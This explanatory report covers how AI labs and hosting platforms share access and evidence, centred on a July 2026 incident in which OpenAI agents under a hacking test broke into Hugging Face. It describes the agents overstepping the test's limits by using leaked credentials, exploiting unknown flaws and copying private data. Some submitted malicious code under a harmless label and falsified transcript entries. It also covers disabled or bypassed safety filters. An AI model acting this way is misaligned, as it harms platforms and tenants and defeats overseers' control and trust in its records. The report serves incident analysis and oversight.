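# Sharing security access and confidential data between AI labs and model hosting platforms

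## What do AI labs and hosting platforms hold that the other might need?

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train advanced AI models. Hosting platforms, such as Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud division, store, distribute or run models and datasets for others. Labs and platforms constantly do business with each other, and sometimes one needs to examine the other's systems, models or records, for example to find a security flaw before an attacker does or to work out what happened after a break-in. Both needs arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

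Letting an AI lab inspect a hosting platform's servers is delicate because many customers share the same infrastructure, and some of them compete with the lab. While helping to secure the servers, the lab could come across a rival's unreleased model or test data, and the rival would have had no say in the arrangement.

### Three kinds of hosting platform

A public hub is a site where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face is the main example. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026. A model's publisher mainly uploads the model weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Much of a hub's material is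 public, but users can also keep a model or dataset private, or decide who may download it.

Besides storing files, a hub previews datasets, runs demonstrations and hosts about a million applications, so its servers constantly process material uploaded by strangers. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, relays developer Martin Alderson's remark that Hugging Face has more interfaces running untrusted models and code than he could count. A hub's business requires running such material, so it has more places to defend than an ordinary website and more reason to want help checking them.

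Cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud run labs' proprietary models for paying customers. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the weights. The weights are the lab's most valuable asset, but they sit in data centres that another company operates, so the lab depends on technical and contractual protections to keep them secret. The customers' prompts pass through the same data centres.

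The third kind of platform rents out computing power, often as sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where customers can run code that might cause harm. One such company, Modal, was involved in the July intrusion. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that a Modal customer had left its own sandboxes open to anyone on the internet and OpenAI's agent used them, but Modal's infrastructure stayed intact. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face amended its own account to agree. The headline of Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) instead suggests a breach of Modal itself. To investigate such an incident fully, an investigator may need records from both the platform and the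 customer, and permission from one does not imply permission from the other.

### What a platform holds

The most sensitive material on a platform mostly belongs to its tenants. A company may keep an unreleased model in a private repository for months, and anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run it. Private datasets can contain training data, customer records or the answers to benchmarks, the standard problem sets that developers use to measure what a model can do. Benchmark answers have no value as a product, but exposing them can make the benchmark useless, because a model that has seen them can score well without having the skill being tested.

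Hugging Face hosts benchmark evaluations as well as models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*. OpenAI's models were drawn to the platform because, according to OpenAI (2026), they inferred that it might host solutions to ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability they were taking. Hugging Face later identified five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to benchmark challenges and solutions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against treating these datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, since Hugging Face also reported access to operational metadata from dataset searches. A competitor could learn a good deal about what a company is building from a record of the datasets it searches for.

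A platform also has its own secrets. Its source code shows how it separates one tenant from another. Its access tokens are strings that programs use in place of passwords, and anyone with a copy of a token can do whatever its owner is allowed to do. Its logs are time-stamped records of events such as sign-ins, downloads and commands. They show how tenants use the service, and they are the main evidence after an intrusion.

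In July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from a security incident to work through. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct a timeline from them and extract indicators of compromise, which are pieces of evidence, such as a stolen credential or a server name, that help others recognise an intrusion. The company ran the analysis on its own machines and counted it as a benefit that no attacker data, including the credentials in it, left its environment. Attack logs are confidential because they can contain working credentials and show where the defences failed.

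### What a lab holds

Unreleased models come first here too. One of the models in the July intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted it, and cut off its own researchers' access. A platform might want to examine such a model to learn what it faced, but a lab has strong reasons to refuse, since the model would show rivals how far the lab's research has got.

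Labs also keep agent traces, the records of an AI agent's reasoning, messages and actions during a run. As Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in an interview printed in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), a trace shows what the engineers asked of the agent and the steps it then took, so a reader can judge whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI itself made the mistake. A platform's log is not enough to judge this because it starts only when the agent reaches the platform. However, an agent that has read a tenant's private file may have copied part of it into its trace, leaving a competitor's data in the lab's records.

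Labs also hold findings about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone could use to do what a system's owner does not allow. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix, so users have no patch to install. Labs now find many such flaws, sometimes without looking for them. In its review after the intrusion, OpenAI found a zero-day and other vulnerabilities in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and fetches software packages, and reported them to JFrog. Until a fix is out, a list of such flaws is dangerous in anyone's hands, but every company that runs the software would want to see it.

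Labs also have evaluation records. These show which test a lab ran, with what instructions, and with which safeguards switched off. OpenAI has said that it ran the July test with its models' usual refusals reduced and without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Someone who knew what the agent did at Hugging Face but not these conditions would draw the wrong conclusions about the products OpenAI sells.

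The two companies' records complemented each other. On 16 July, Hugging Face could describe the intruder's behaviour in detail but did not know which model was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own, using records that only it had.

### One company in several roles

Rules for sharing access and data are harder to write because a lab can have several roles in relation to a platform. OpenAI publishes open-weight models on Hugging Face, which makes it a user of the platform. It also supplies Hugging Face with models for security work, so it has a part in testing the platform's defences. And it competes with the open models that Hugging Face distributes.

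In July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack as a customer of Anthropic, using its Opus and Fable models. Forlini reports that when the models refused much of the work, the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Delangue told CBS News that they had used a version modified by Nvidia.

Nvidia's position is even more complicated. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and Huang says it is already the platform's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. It also sells chips to OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Fortune (2026) notes that all four are developing their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own a platform where its customers and competitors, often the same companies, keep private files.

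A critic quoted in an earlier article by Fortune (2026) expects the new owner to have an incentive to favour Nvidia over its competitors, even without a conspiracy, because of "the dynamics of ownership". Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia hardware. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be central to the American and European reviews of the deal. The promise covers who may use the platform and on what hardware, but an owner can treat every publisher equally and still be able to read their files. Huang's announcement contains nothing about which Nvidia employees could see a tenant's private material.

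Cloud providers have faced a version of this conflict for years. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and they run its Claude models for their cloud customers while selling models that compete with Claude.

### Four transactions that people often confuse

News reports tend to use "sharing access" or "collaboration" for four different kinds of security dealings between labs and platforms, which put different secrets at risk.

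| Transaction | Who gives | Who receives | Whose secrets are at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a restricted model | The lab, which lets others use the model but keeps the weights | The platform's security staff | The lab's; also the platform's and its tenants', if staff put confidential data into prompts |
| Outside security test | The platform, which permits someone to probe its systems | A security firm, an independent researcher or a lab | The platform's and its tenants' |
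| Exchange of evidence | The lab gives traces and the platform gives logs | Each other | Both companies', and those of anyone whose data is in the records |
| Independent examination | The lab, the platform or both | An examiner from outside both companies | Those of whoever opens its records, and of third parties who appear in them |

Hugging Face complained that its analysts had to submit real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. For such cases, labs have set up trusted access programmes, which give vetted defenders models that the public cannot use, or models that refuse fewer of their requests. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. The platform's staff do the work, so nobody from the lab has to enter the platform's systems. Information can still reach the lab, because every log or piece of source code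 that an analyst pastes into a prompt goes to wherever the model runs.

An outside security test gives access in the opposite direction, from the platform to the tester. It is usually a penetration test, in which the tester tries to break into a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. This permission is the authorisation, and its scope is the systems, accounts, methods and dates it covers. Membership of a trusted access programme does not include this authorisation. OpenAI's statement describes helping Hugging Face's own teams to improve their defences with its models, and mentions no permission for OpenAI's staff to test the platform. The difference matters most to the tenants. A platform's own analyst who uses a better model still sees only what the platform could already see, but an outside tester who finds a serious flaw on a shared platform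 may be one step away from the tenants' files.

After an incident, the lab and the platform each need evidence from the other. In July Delangue asked OpenAI for the agents' full execution traces and $100 million worth of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* explains that the traces are a more direct record of how the models understood their task and changed tactics than a technical report, which gives the company's own view of events.

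Delangue also wanted the traces made public, which is a much larger request than a private handover. If OpenAI gave traces to Hugging Face alone, one company would learn how OpenAI tests its models, and the tenants' data in the traces would return to the platform it came from. Publication would show both to every competitor, unless someone first removed the sensitive parts. A lab can also help by sharing far less than a trace. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes later. JFrog needed to know what was wrong with Artifactory but could repair it without OpenAI's test records.

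An independent examiner can answer questions about one side's confidential records without the other side seeing them. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done in its own network and in Hugging Face's. It also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems, to assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face brought in its own forensic specialists. Examiners commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement, a contract in which they promise not to reveal confidential information or use it for other purposes.

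The platform and the public then receive findings instead of raw material, which protects the secrets of the lab and of any tenant whose data is in the traces. But they have to trust the examiner, and also trust that the company under examination, which often chooses the examiner and supplies the records, has left out nothing important. METR and Redwood Research committed to publishing the terms of their engagement and the scope of their evaluation with their findings, so that readers could judge how much they had been able to see.

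## What did OpenAI and Hugging Face share after the July 2026 intrusion, and with whom?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the production servers that run Hugging Face's public service. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time and had not told the agents to attack anything outside the test. An internal research prototype drove most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, was also involved.

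Over the next six weeks, the two companies exchanged enough evidence to establish whose models were responsible, and each published a long account of the intrusion. OpenAI also notified other companies whose software or customer accounts its agents had used. It gave three outside researchers more than a thousand agent traces, but the public has seen only excerpts.

### What the agents reached

Much of the public evidence about the damage comes from OpenAI, whose models caused it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the models had run code on 41 production workers, the server processes that prepare hosted datasets for viewing, and had downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's code.

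On 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. On 27 July it released a long technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The table below compares OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's findings, as given in two outside summaries, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* and SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*.

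| | Hugging Face's account, July | OpenAI's account, August |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Agents kept code running on eleven machines and had administrator access to several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together) | Agents ran code on 41 workers, fully controlled at least one machine and had administrator-level access to one cluster and a foothold in another |
| Hugging Face's own code | Agents had the power to change code, but a review found no unauthorised changes | Agents downloaded four private repositories and modified one |
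| Tenants' data | Agents read five datasets of benchmark solutions, and records of dataset searches | Agents took selected rows and archives from private datasets, including a 731 MB file from a user's account |
| Databases | Agents read an internal database of the dataset service but never reached the hub's main database | Agents obtained limited results from the dataset service's database |
| Published models and software | No tampering | No change reached a release |

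The server figures do not necessarily conflict, since one machine can run several workers. The entries on source code are harder to reconcile. OpenAI describes an agent modifying a private repository and proposing a change to Hugging Face's code, which triggered an automatic test run. The proposal never became part of the product, and the branch that held it no longer exists. Hugging Face evidently knew about the proposal, because noze's summary also mentions it. Hugging Face's reviewers may have counted only changes that were still there when they looked. A customer who read only the July finding could easily have concluded that the agents had not changed the code.

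Hugging Face's network records ruled out bulk extraction from the internal database, according to noze. Dubach cautions that finding no bulk extraction in the logs Hugging Face reviewed does not mean that no data left. OpenAI's report gives examples of data that did. Besides the 731 MB file, agents copied an encrypted version of a private 16 MB archive from CyberGym, another test of hacking ability, into a public dataset on Hugging Face. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. While those rows were there, a competitor of their owner could have downloaded them without breaking into anything.

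The security training organisation SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure and initially said the agents had taken no user data. noze also concluded from the July timeline that customer data was safe. But Dubach counts the five datasets as customer content, and OpenAI traces the 731 MB file to a user's account. Hugging Face's statement is consistent with these accounts only if "user data" means something like personal records and excludes private files that users uploaded, a definition that the owner of a benchmark with leaked answers would be unlikely to accept.

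OpenAI's first statement also needed correcting in one respect. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database". SOC Prime explains that the five datasets were in a separate database belonging to the dataset service, and that connection restrictions kept the agents out of the hub's main production database. For most tenants the second fact is more important, because the main database holds the hub's central records.

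The companies date the events differently too. Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran commands on its servers, because it includes the agents' earlier activity on a Modal customer's system. It ends on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

OpenAI's account is the more damaging of the two and probably the more complete on what the agents took. OpenAI had the agents' own records, which show what they were looking for and where they put it. Hugging Face could see only what had passed through its systems, and it wrote its first notice six weeks before OpenAI's account and its timeline a month before.

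### How the two companies matched their evidence

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. It had informed law enforcement agencies, and it advised all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It promised to directly contact anyone affected.

OpenAI, which kept data on Hugging Face, got in touch the next day to find out whether the intruder had reached that data. It was acting only as a worried customer and had not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

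On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Investigators traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test, and at first saw no link with Hugging Face. They preserved files from an account on a storage service run by another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

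OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It also reported two more matches from its investigation, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible for the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the exchange his favourite detail of OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

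The three matches were not equally strong evidence. The matching credentials showed only that the two investigations might concern the same incident, as OpenAI put it, because more than one intruder can get the same stolen password. The storage account was better evidence because both companies had found it independently and the agents had been storing files in it. The server name pointed to OpenAI in particular because the server was part of its internal research environment.

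All three are indicators of compromise, and exchanging them exposed little confidential information. The credentials already belonged to Hugging Face, and a server name and an account name reveal little about how a company trains models or protects its tenants. Neither company had to hand over a trace, a customer's file or source code to identify where the intrusion came from.

The companies were already in contact on 17 July. If Hugging Face had extracted the server name by then, showing it to OpenAI could have produced the match three days earlier. But OpenAI was asking whether its own files were safe, and neither company had reason to treat the conversation as one in which an attacker and a victim were exchanging evidence.

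OpenAI also had earlier warnings of its own. In late May an internal team saw agents accessing the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI's public report of late August says that, also in May, agents in an unrelated research run found six Hugging Face users' tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this unauthorised use of Hugging Face accounts with the July intrusion, which happened about six weeks later. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged further suspicious activity, which responders linked to ExploitGym, but they advised that the test could continue.

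OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July, one day after the match. It named GPT-5.6 Sol but described the other model only as a more capable pre-release one. Its statement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that no company could solve AI safety by working in secret.

Hugging Face then published its timeline on 27 July, with contributions from OpenAI. Those contributions helped make the timeline more complete, but they also mean the two companies' accounts are not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. In an interactive replay of the same events, Hugging Face notes that it removed or generalised live credentials, server names and indicators before publication. Other companies could learn from the timeline how such an attack unfolds, but to check their own logs for the same intruder,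 they would have needed to get the missing indicators privately from Hugging Face or OpenAI.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, together with a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary is vaguer about the damage. It mentions "dozens" of servers and "limited private data" and leaves out the four code repositories, so a tenant trying to judge its own exposure would have needed the full report.

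### Who else OpenAI notified

OpenAI contacted JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, before it contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had compromised OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory in late June and caused an outage on 4 July. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI blocked that route and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but within a day or two the agents were exploiting a different flaw that neither company knew about. Reporting the first flaw promptly helped JFrog's other customers, but could not make it safe to resume the tests.

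After the intrusion, OpenAI reported the other flaws it had found and helped JFrog reproduce them and check the fixes. OpenAI mentioned only "third-party software" in its statement of 21 July. It named Artifactory a week later, after JFrog had published its own notice. Willison (2026) found eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the notes for a new version of Artifactory. The week's delay gave JFrog time to prepare, although anyone following the story could tell that some widely used package software had a serious flaw.

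At Modal, the agents got in through a customer's application and did not compromise Modal's own platform. They took over the application's container because the customer was running CyberGym tests in it, and they also obtained private CyberGym files from Hugging Face.

OpenAI has not named Organization 1 in its public accounts of the incident. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used an Organization 1 user's account to store credentials and other material from Hugging Face. OpenAI preserved this material as evidence, then arranged for the publicly accessible files to be removed. It found no sign that the agents had affected anything else at Organization 1. Anonymity spares Organization 1 some embarrassment and does little harm to its other customers if OpenAI's finding is right, but those customers have no way to ask whether it is.

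In its 28 July update, OpenAI said that during the Hugging Face incident its agents had used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI also reported access to "a few accounts" in unrelated tests. It promised to keep notifying the owners of the services directly, but did not mention the people or companies who held the accounts. These account holders most needed to know, since their passwords were publicly exposed, and they would have to rely on each service to tell them.

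*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face explains that OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and that ExploitGym's maintainers were not involved in running it. Readers might otherwise have suspected them of some part in the intrusion, because the agents were looking for answers to that benchmark. ExploitGym's maintainers and CyberGym's developers have reason to want to know exactly which private solutions the agents read.

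### The dispute over traces

Sharing notices and indicators was uncontroversial, but sharing the agents' full traces was disputed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue met OpenAI executives and then, on 25 July, made public his requests that the company release the traces and provide $100 million worth of computing power.

He argued that the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent deserved an unprecedented response. He wanted researchers everywhere to be able to study what the agents did, and Hugging Face's community to have the computing power to build defences using both open and closed models. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that others in the industry also wanted to know more, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour.

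Some security researchers rejected Delangue's premise. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026) reports their view that OpenAI had simply failed to isolate a test properly. On that reading, OpenAI made an ordinary human mistake and owed an apology rather than a fund. OpenAI's later report partly supports each side. The agents found previously unknown flaws, so they did more than take advantage of a careless setup. But OpenAI had restarted the tests days after agents had taken control of the same software. Its responders had noticed in June that agents were using that software to exchange messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know this.

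Delangue's two requests are independent, and the one for traces is much stronger. Traces are useful evidence of what happened, whether the main cause was the model or the people who set up the test. The computing power looks more like compensation, but it would have gone to Hugging Face's wider community, not to the tenants whose files the agents copied. Hugging Face also had a stake in the outcome. According to The Next Web, a day after Delangue's post Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a 37-member group that argues for open models in security work. Hugging Face was a founding member, and OpenAI did not belong.

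OpenAI did not publicly refuse, but its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July because the investigation was still going on. The next day, a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI would publish a technical report "for everyone" after the review. OpenAI was not obliged to go further. The Next Web pointed out at the time that Delangue had not sued and no regulator had ordered disclosure.

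The Next Web suggests that OpenAI had little incentive to publish the full traces, because they would show competitors how its systems behave with their safeguards lowered. This is the outlet's interpretation, but documents released later point to three kinds of material in the traces that OpenAI could have grounds to withhold.

One reason to withhold the traces is that they contain details that would help an attacker, including working attack methods and credentials that may still work. Hugging Face removed the same sort of detail from its own timeline, so the two companies agree on the principle of withholding it. This reason weakens as software makers fix the flaws and owners replace their credentials.

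Other companies' data, such as private files that agents may have copied into their traces, is a more lasting problem. The traces also mention outside services that nobody has publicly connected with the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report on the METR and Redwood Research examination, leaves out several search terms because they would have identified such services. Removing all of this from the traces would be a very large job. Many traces run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so no team could check them all by hand, and an automatic filter might miss a tenant's file. If OpenAI published traces that still contained such a file, it would expose the victim a second time.

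OpenAI also has a reason to withhold traces to protect its trade secrets. A competitor might use a trace of a model's reasoning to work out something about how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to print only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, citing intellectual property, and removed some figures about the length of the traces. This reason remains just as strong after the software is fixed. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because they would need to see a passage to confirm that it contains a secret.

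These reasons don't rule out publishing a cleaned selection, and in August OpenAI published short extracts from the agents' reasoning and messages. In one extract, an agent recognises that attacking Hugging Face is "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI chose the extracts, and Delangue wanted researchers to be able to examine the material themselves.

OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, and in its 26 August summary it did not announce that it would release the full traces or grant computing power. It did admit Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which helps the platform's own staff but is much less than Delangue asked for.

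### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI's main alternative to publishing the traces was to let outsiders read them on its premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

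Their two main sources were a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for each other on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. No other outsider is known to have seen nearly as much of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI assured them that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had.

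OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first signs of trouble in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems, which lasted until 19 July. The scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June or kept them suspended after the outage in July. OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

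The way OpenAI chose the transcripts was a second problem. On their first two visits, the examiners had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that had read the messages but stayed out of the attack. The examiners asked how OpenAI had assembled the data, and their second private report pointed out that it was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, selected simply because the agent had used the main message board.

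To test the larger set, the examiners drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it, mainly because some had gaps or stopped early. The test could not measure how much of the agents' communication with each other happened elsewhere, but scans of the transcripts suggested that it was a small share.

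There were also doubts about whether the records were genuine. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the known cases were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The examiners thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. Outside examiners cannot easily avoid this problem, because a company may not think to preserve evidence for them until well after the event.

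OpenAI's right to edit the published report is probably the most obvious target for criticism. The two sides agreed at the start that the examiners could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and that OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. The examiners' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, most of which therefore had to be cut or paraphrased. The published version marks the paraphrases with special brackets. The examiners state at the top that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

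That statement is a useful safeguard because it commits the authors personally and lets readers see where to be suspicious. One of the noted gaps is how OpenAI trained and used the research prototype. Readers who want to know why this model behaved as it did need that information more than almost anything else, and they have to take OpenAI's word that it is a trade secret.

The report is unusually frank about a subtler pressure on its authors. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting examiners in after a serious incident. They write that these concerns affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the reported facts while suspecting that the tone might otherwise have been harsher. The same concerns may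 have influenced their praise for OpenAI's openness, which they say sets an excellent precedent.

The three examiners could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. OpenAI's safety filters interfered with the analysis at first, as other companies' filters had when Hugging Face analysed its logs, so OpenAI switched its filters off for the examiners.

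The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking label, and the analyst describing this did not make clear that it was deceptive. The examiners found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They defend using AI on the grounds that they could not otherwise have done the investigation in the time available.

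A rival lab's model would have had no such connection with the suspects, but using it through the rival's servers would have sent OpenAI's confidential traces to a competitor. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though such a model might have analyzed the traces less well. Hugging Face had kept its attack logs in-house by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

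When Hugging Face published its timeline in July, noze listed independent forensic confirmation as still missing. The METR and Redwood examination did not provide it, because it dealt with the agents' behaviour and drew on OpenAI's records. The specialists who examined the technical evidence worked for one of the two companies. Hugging Face hired its own, and OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. A tenant that wants to know whether the agents opened its private files still has to rely on Hugging Face, OpenAI and the advisers they chose.

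## How does a platform use a lab's restricted models to test its own security?

To use a lab's strongest security models, a platform has to join the lab's trusted access programme, which means proving its identity, accepting limits on what its staff may do and agreeing to monitoring. The model then refuses fewer staff requests, so they can use it to look for flaws in the platform's code or work out what an intruder did. But the code and logs normally go to the lab's servers, where they may stay for a month or more. A platform can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

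### Why hosted models refused Hugging Face's log

When Hugging Face tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, the providers' automatic filters blocked the attack commands it contained. A defender's request to explain malicious code looks much like an attacker's. To tell them apart, a provider needs to know who is asking, and trusted access programmes check this in advance.

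Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. AI agents running on it mapped the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours rather than the usual days. It had switched models only to get past the filters, but the switch also kept the credentials in house. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have an open-weight model vetted and ready before an incident.

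The company has not published GLM-5.2's error rate or the cost of the analysis. Its experience shows that an open model could do this work, but not whether the hosted models would have done it better without their filters.

The OpenAI programme that Hugging Face joined in July had two levels, according to the June version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*. One gave verified defenders GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, and the other offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI did not announce which level Hugging Face received.

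### Joining OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI now runs the programme under the name Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis and code review. The Red tier is for advanced testing and vulnerability research, and only organisations can apply. A company joins in five steps, as set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

1. The owner of the company's OpenAI account applies for Blue in the account settings, or asks an OpenAI representative about Red. OpenAI may ask about the security team, the work it plans and the account it will use.
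2. Persona, an identity-checking firm, may ask the company to prove that it is a genuine business. OpenAI then makes its own checks.
3. OpenAI decides, and tells the company which users, models and accounts the approval covers. Buying more of OpenAI's services does not guarantee approval.
4. An administrator switches on the access, which is off by default, for approved staff or for a particular internal project.
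5. The staff send a harmless request to check the setup, then start with a narrow task, such as examining one code repository.

Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults with a paid plan. They must pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key.

Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and only for their own organisation's security. A hub could therefore use Daybreak to examine its own servers but could not offer its tenants a Daybreak scan of their private models. Whether a hub could run tenants' uploads through the model as part of its own defences is less clear, because OpenAI bars "customer-facing workflows" and "downstream product traffic". A hub would need OpenAI to clarify this before sending the model any tenant's file.

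A model may still refuse requests from an approved platform. OpenAI uses filters outside the model to screen requests, and the model's training also leads it to decline some requests that pass the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models complied with advanced requests, such as building a working attack from several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available only with Red access, completed 95.0%.

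Blue could still have helped Hugging Face despite the 2.0% figure. The test consisted of requests to create attacks, whereas Hugging Face wanted to understand one that had already happened, and Blue removes the filters that blocked Hugging Face. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio also says that Blue closes the gap that Hugging Face's responders ran into, but adds that a company still has to control what an AI agent can reach inside its own systems.

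However, Blue reduces refusals only on GPT-6 Sol and older models. A member needs Red to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval, and by default it accepts requests only from network addresses that the company has registered.

The specialised models are not always the better choice for a platform. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws in code, according to OpenAI's announcement, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that it beat OpenAI's other models on every task. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A platform that mainly wants to repair its code needs a clear report more than a working attack.

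OpenAI monitors members' use and can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Its contract requires members to immediately report suspected misuse of their approved credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the member must cover OpenAI's costs, with no cap. Hugging Face lost several credentials in July, and a thief who also stole a Daybreak key would have gained access to a model that refuses fewer requests.

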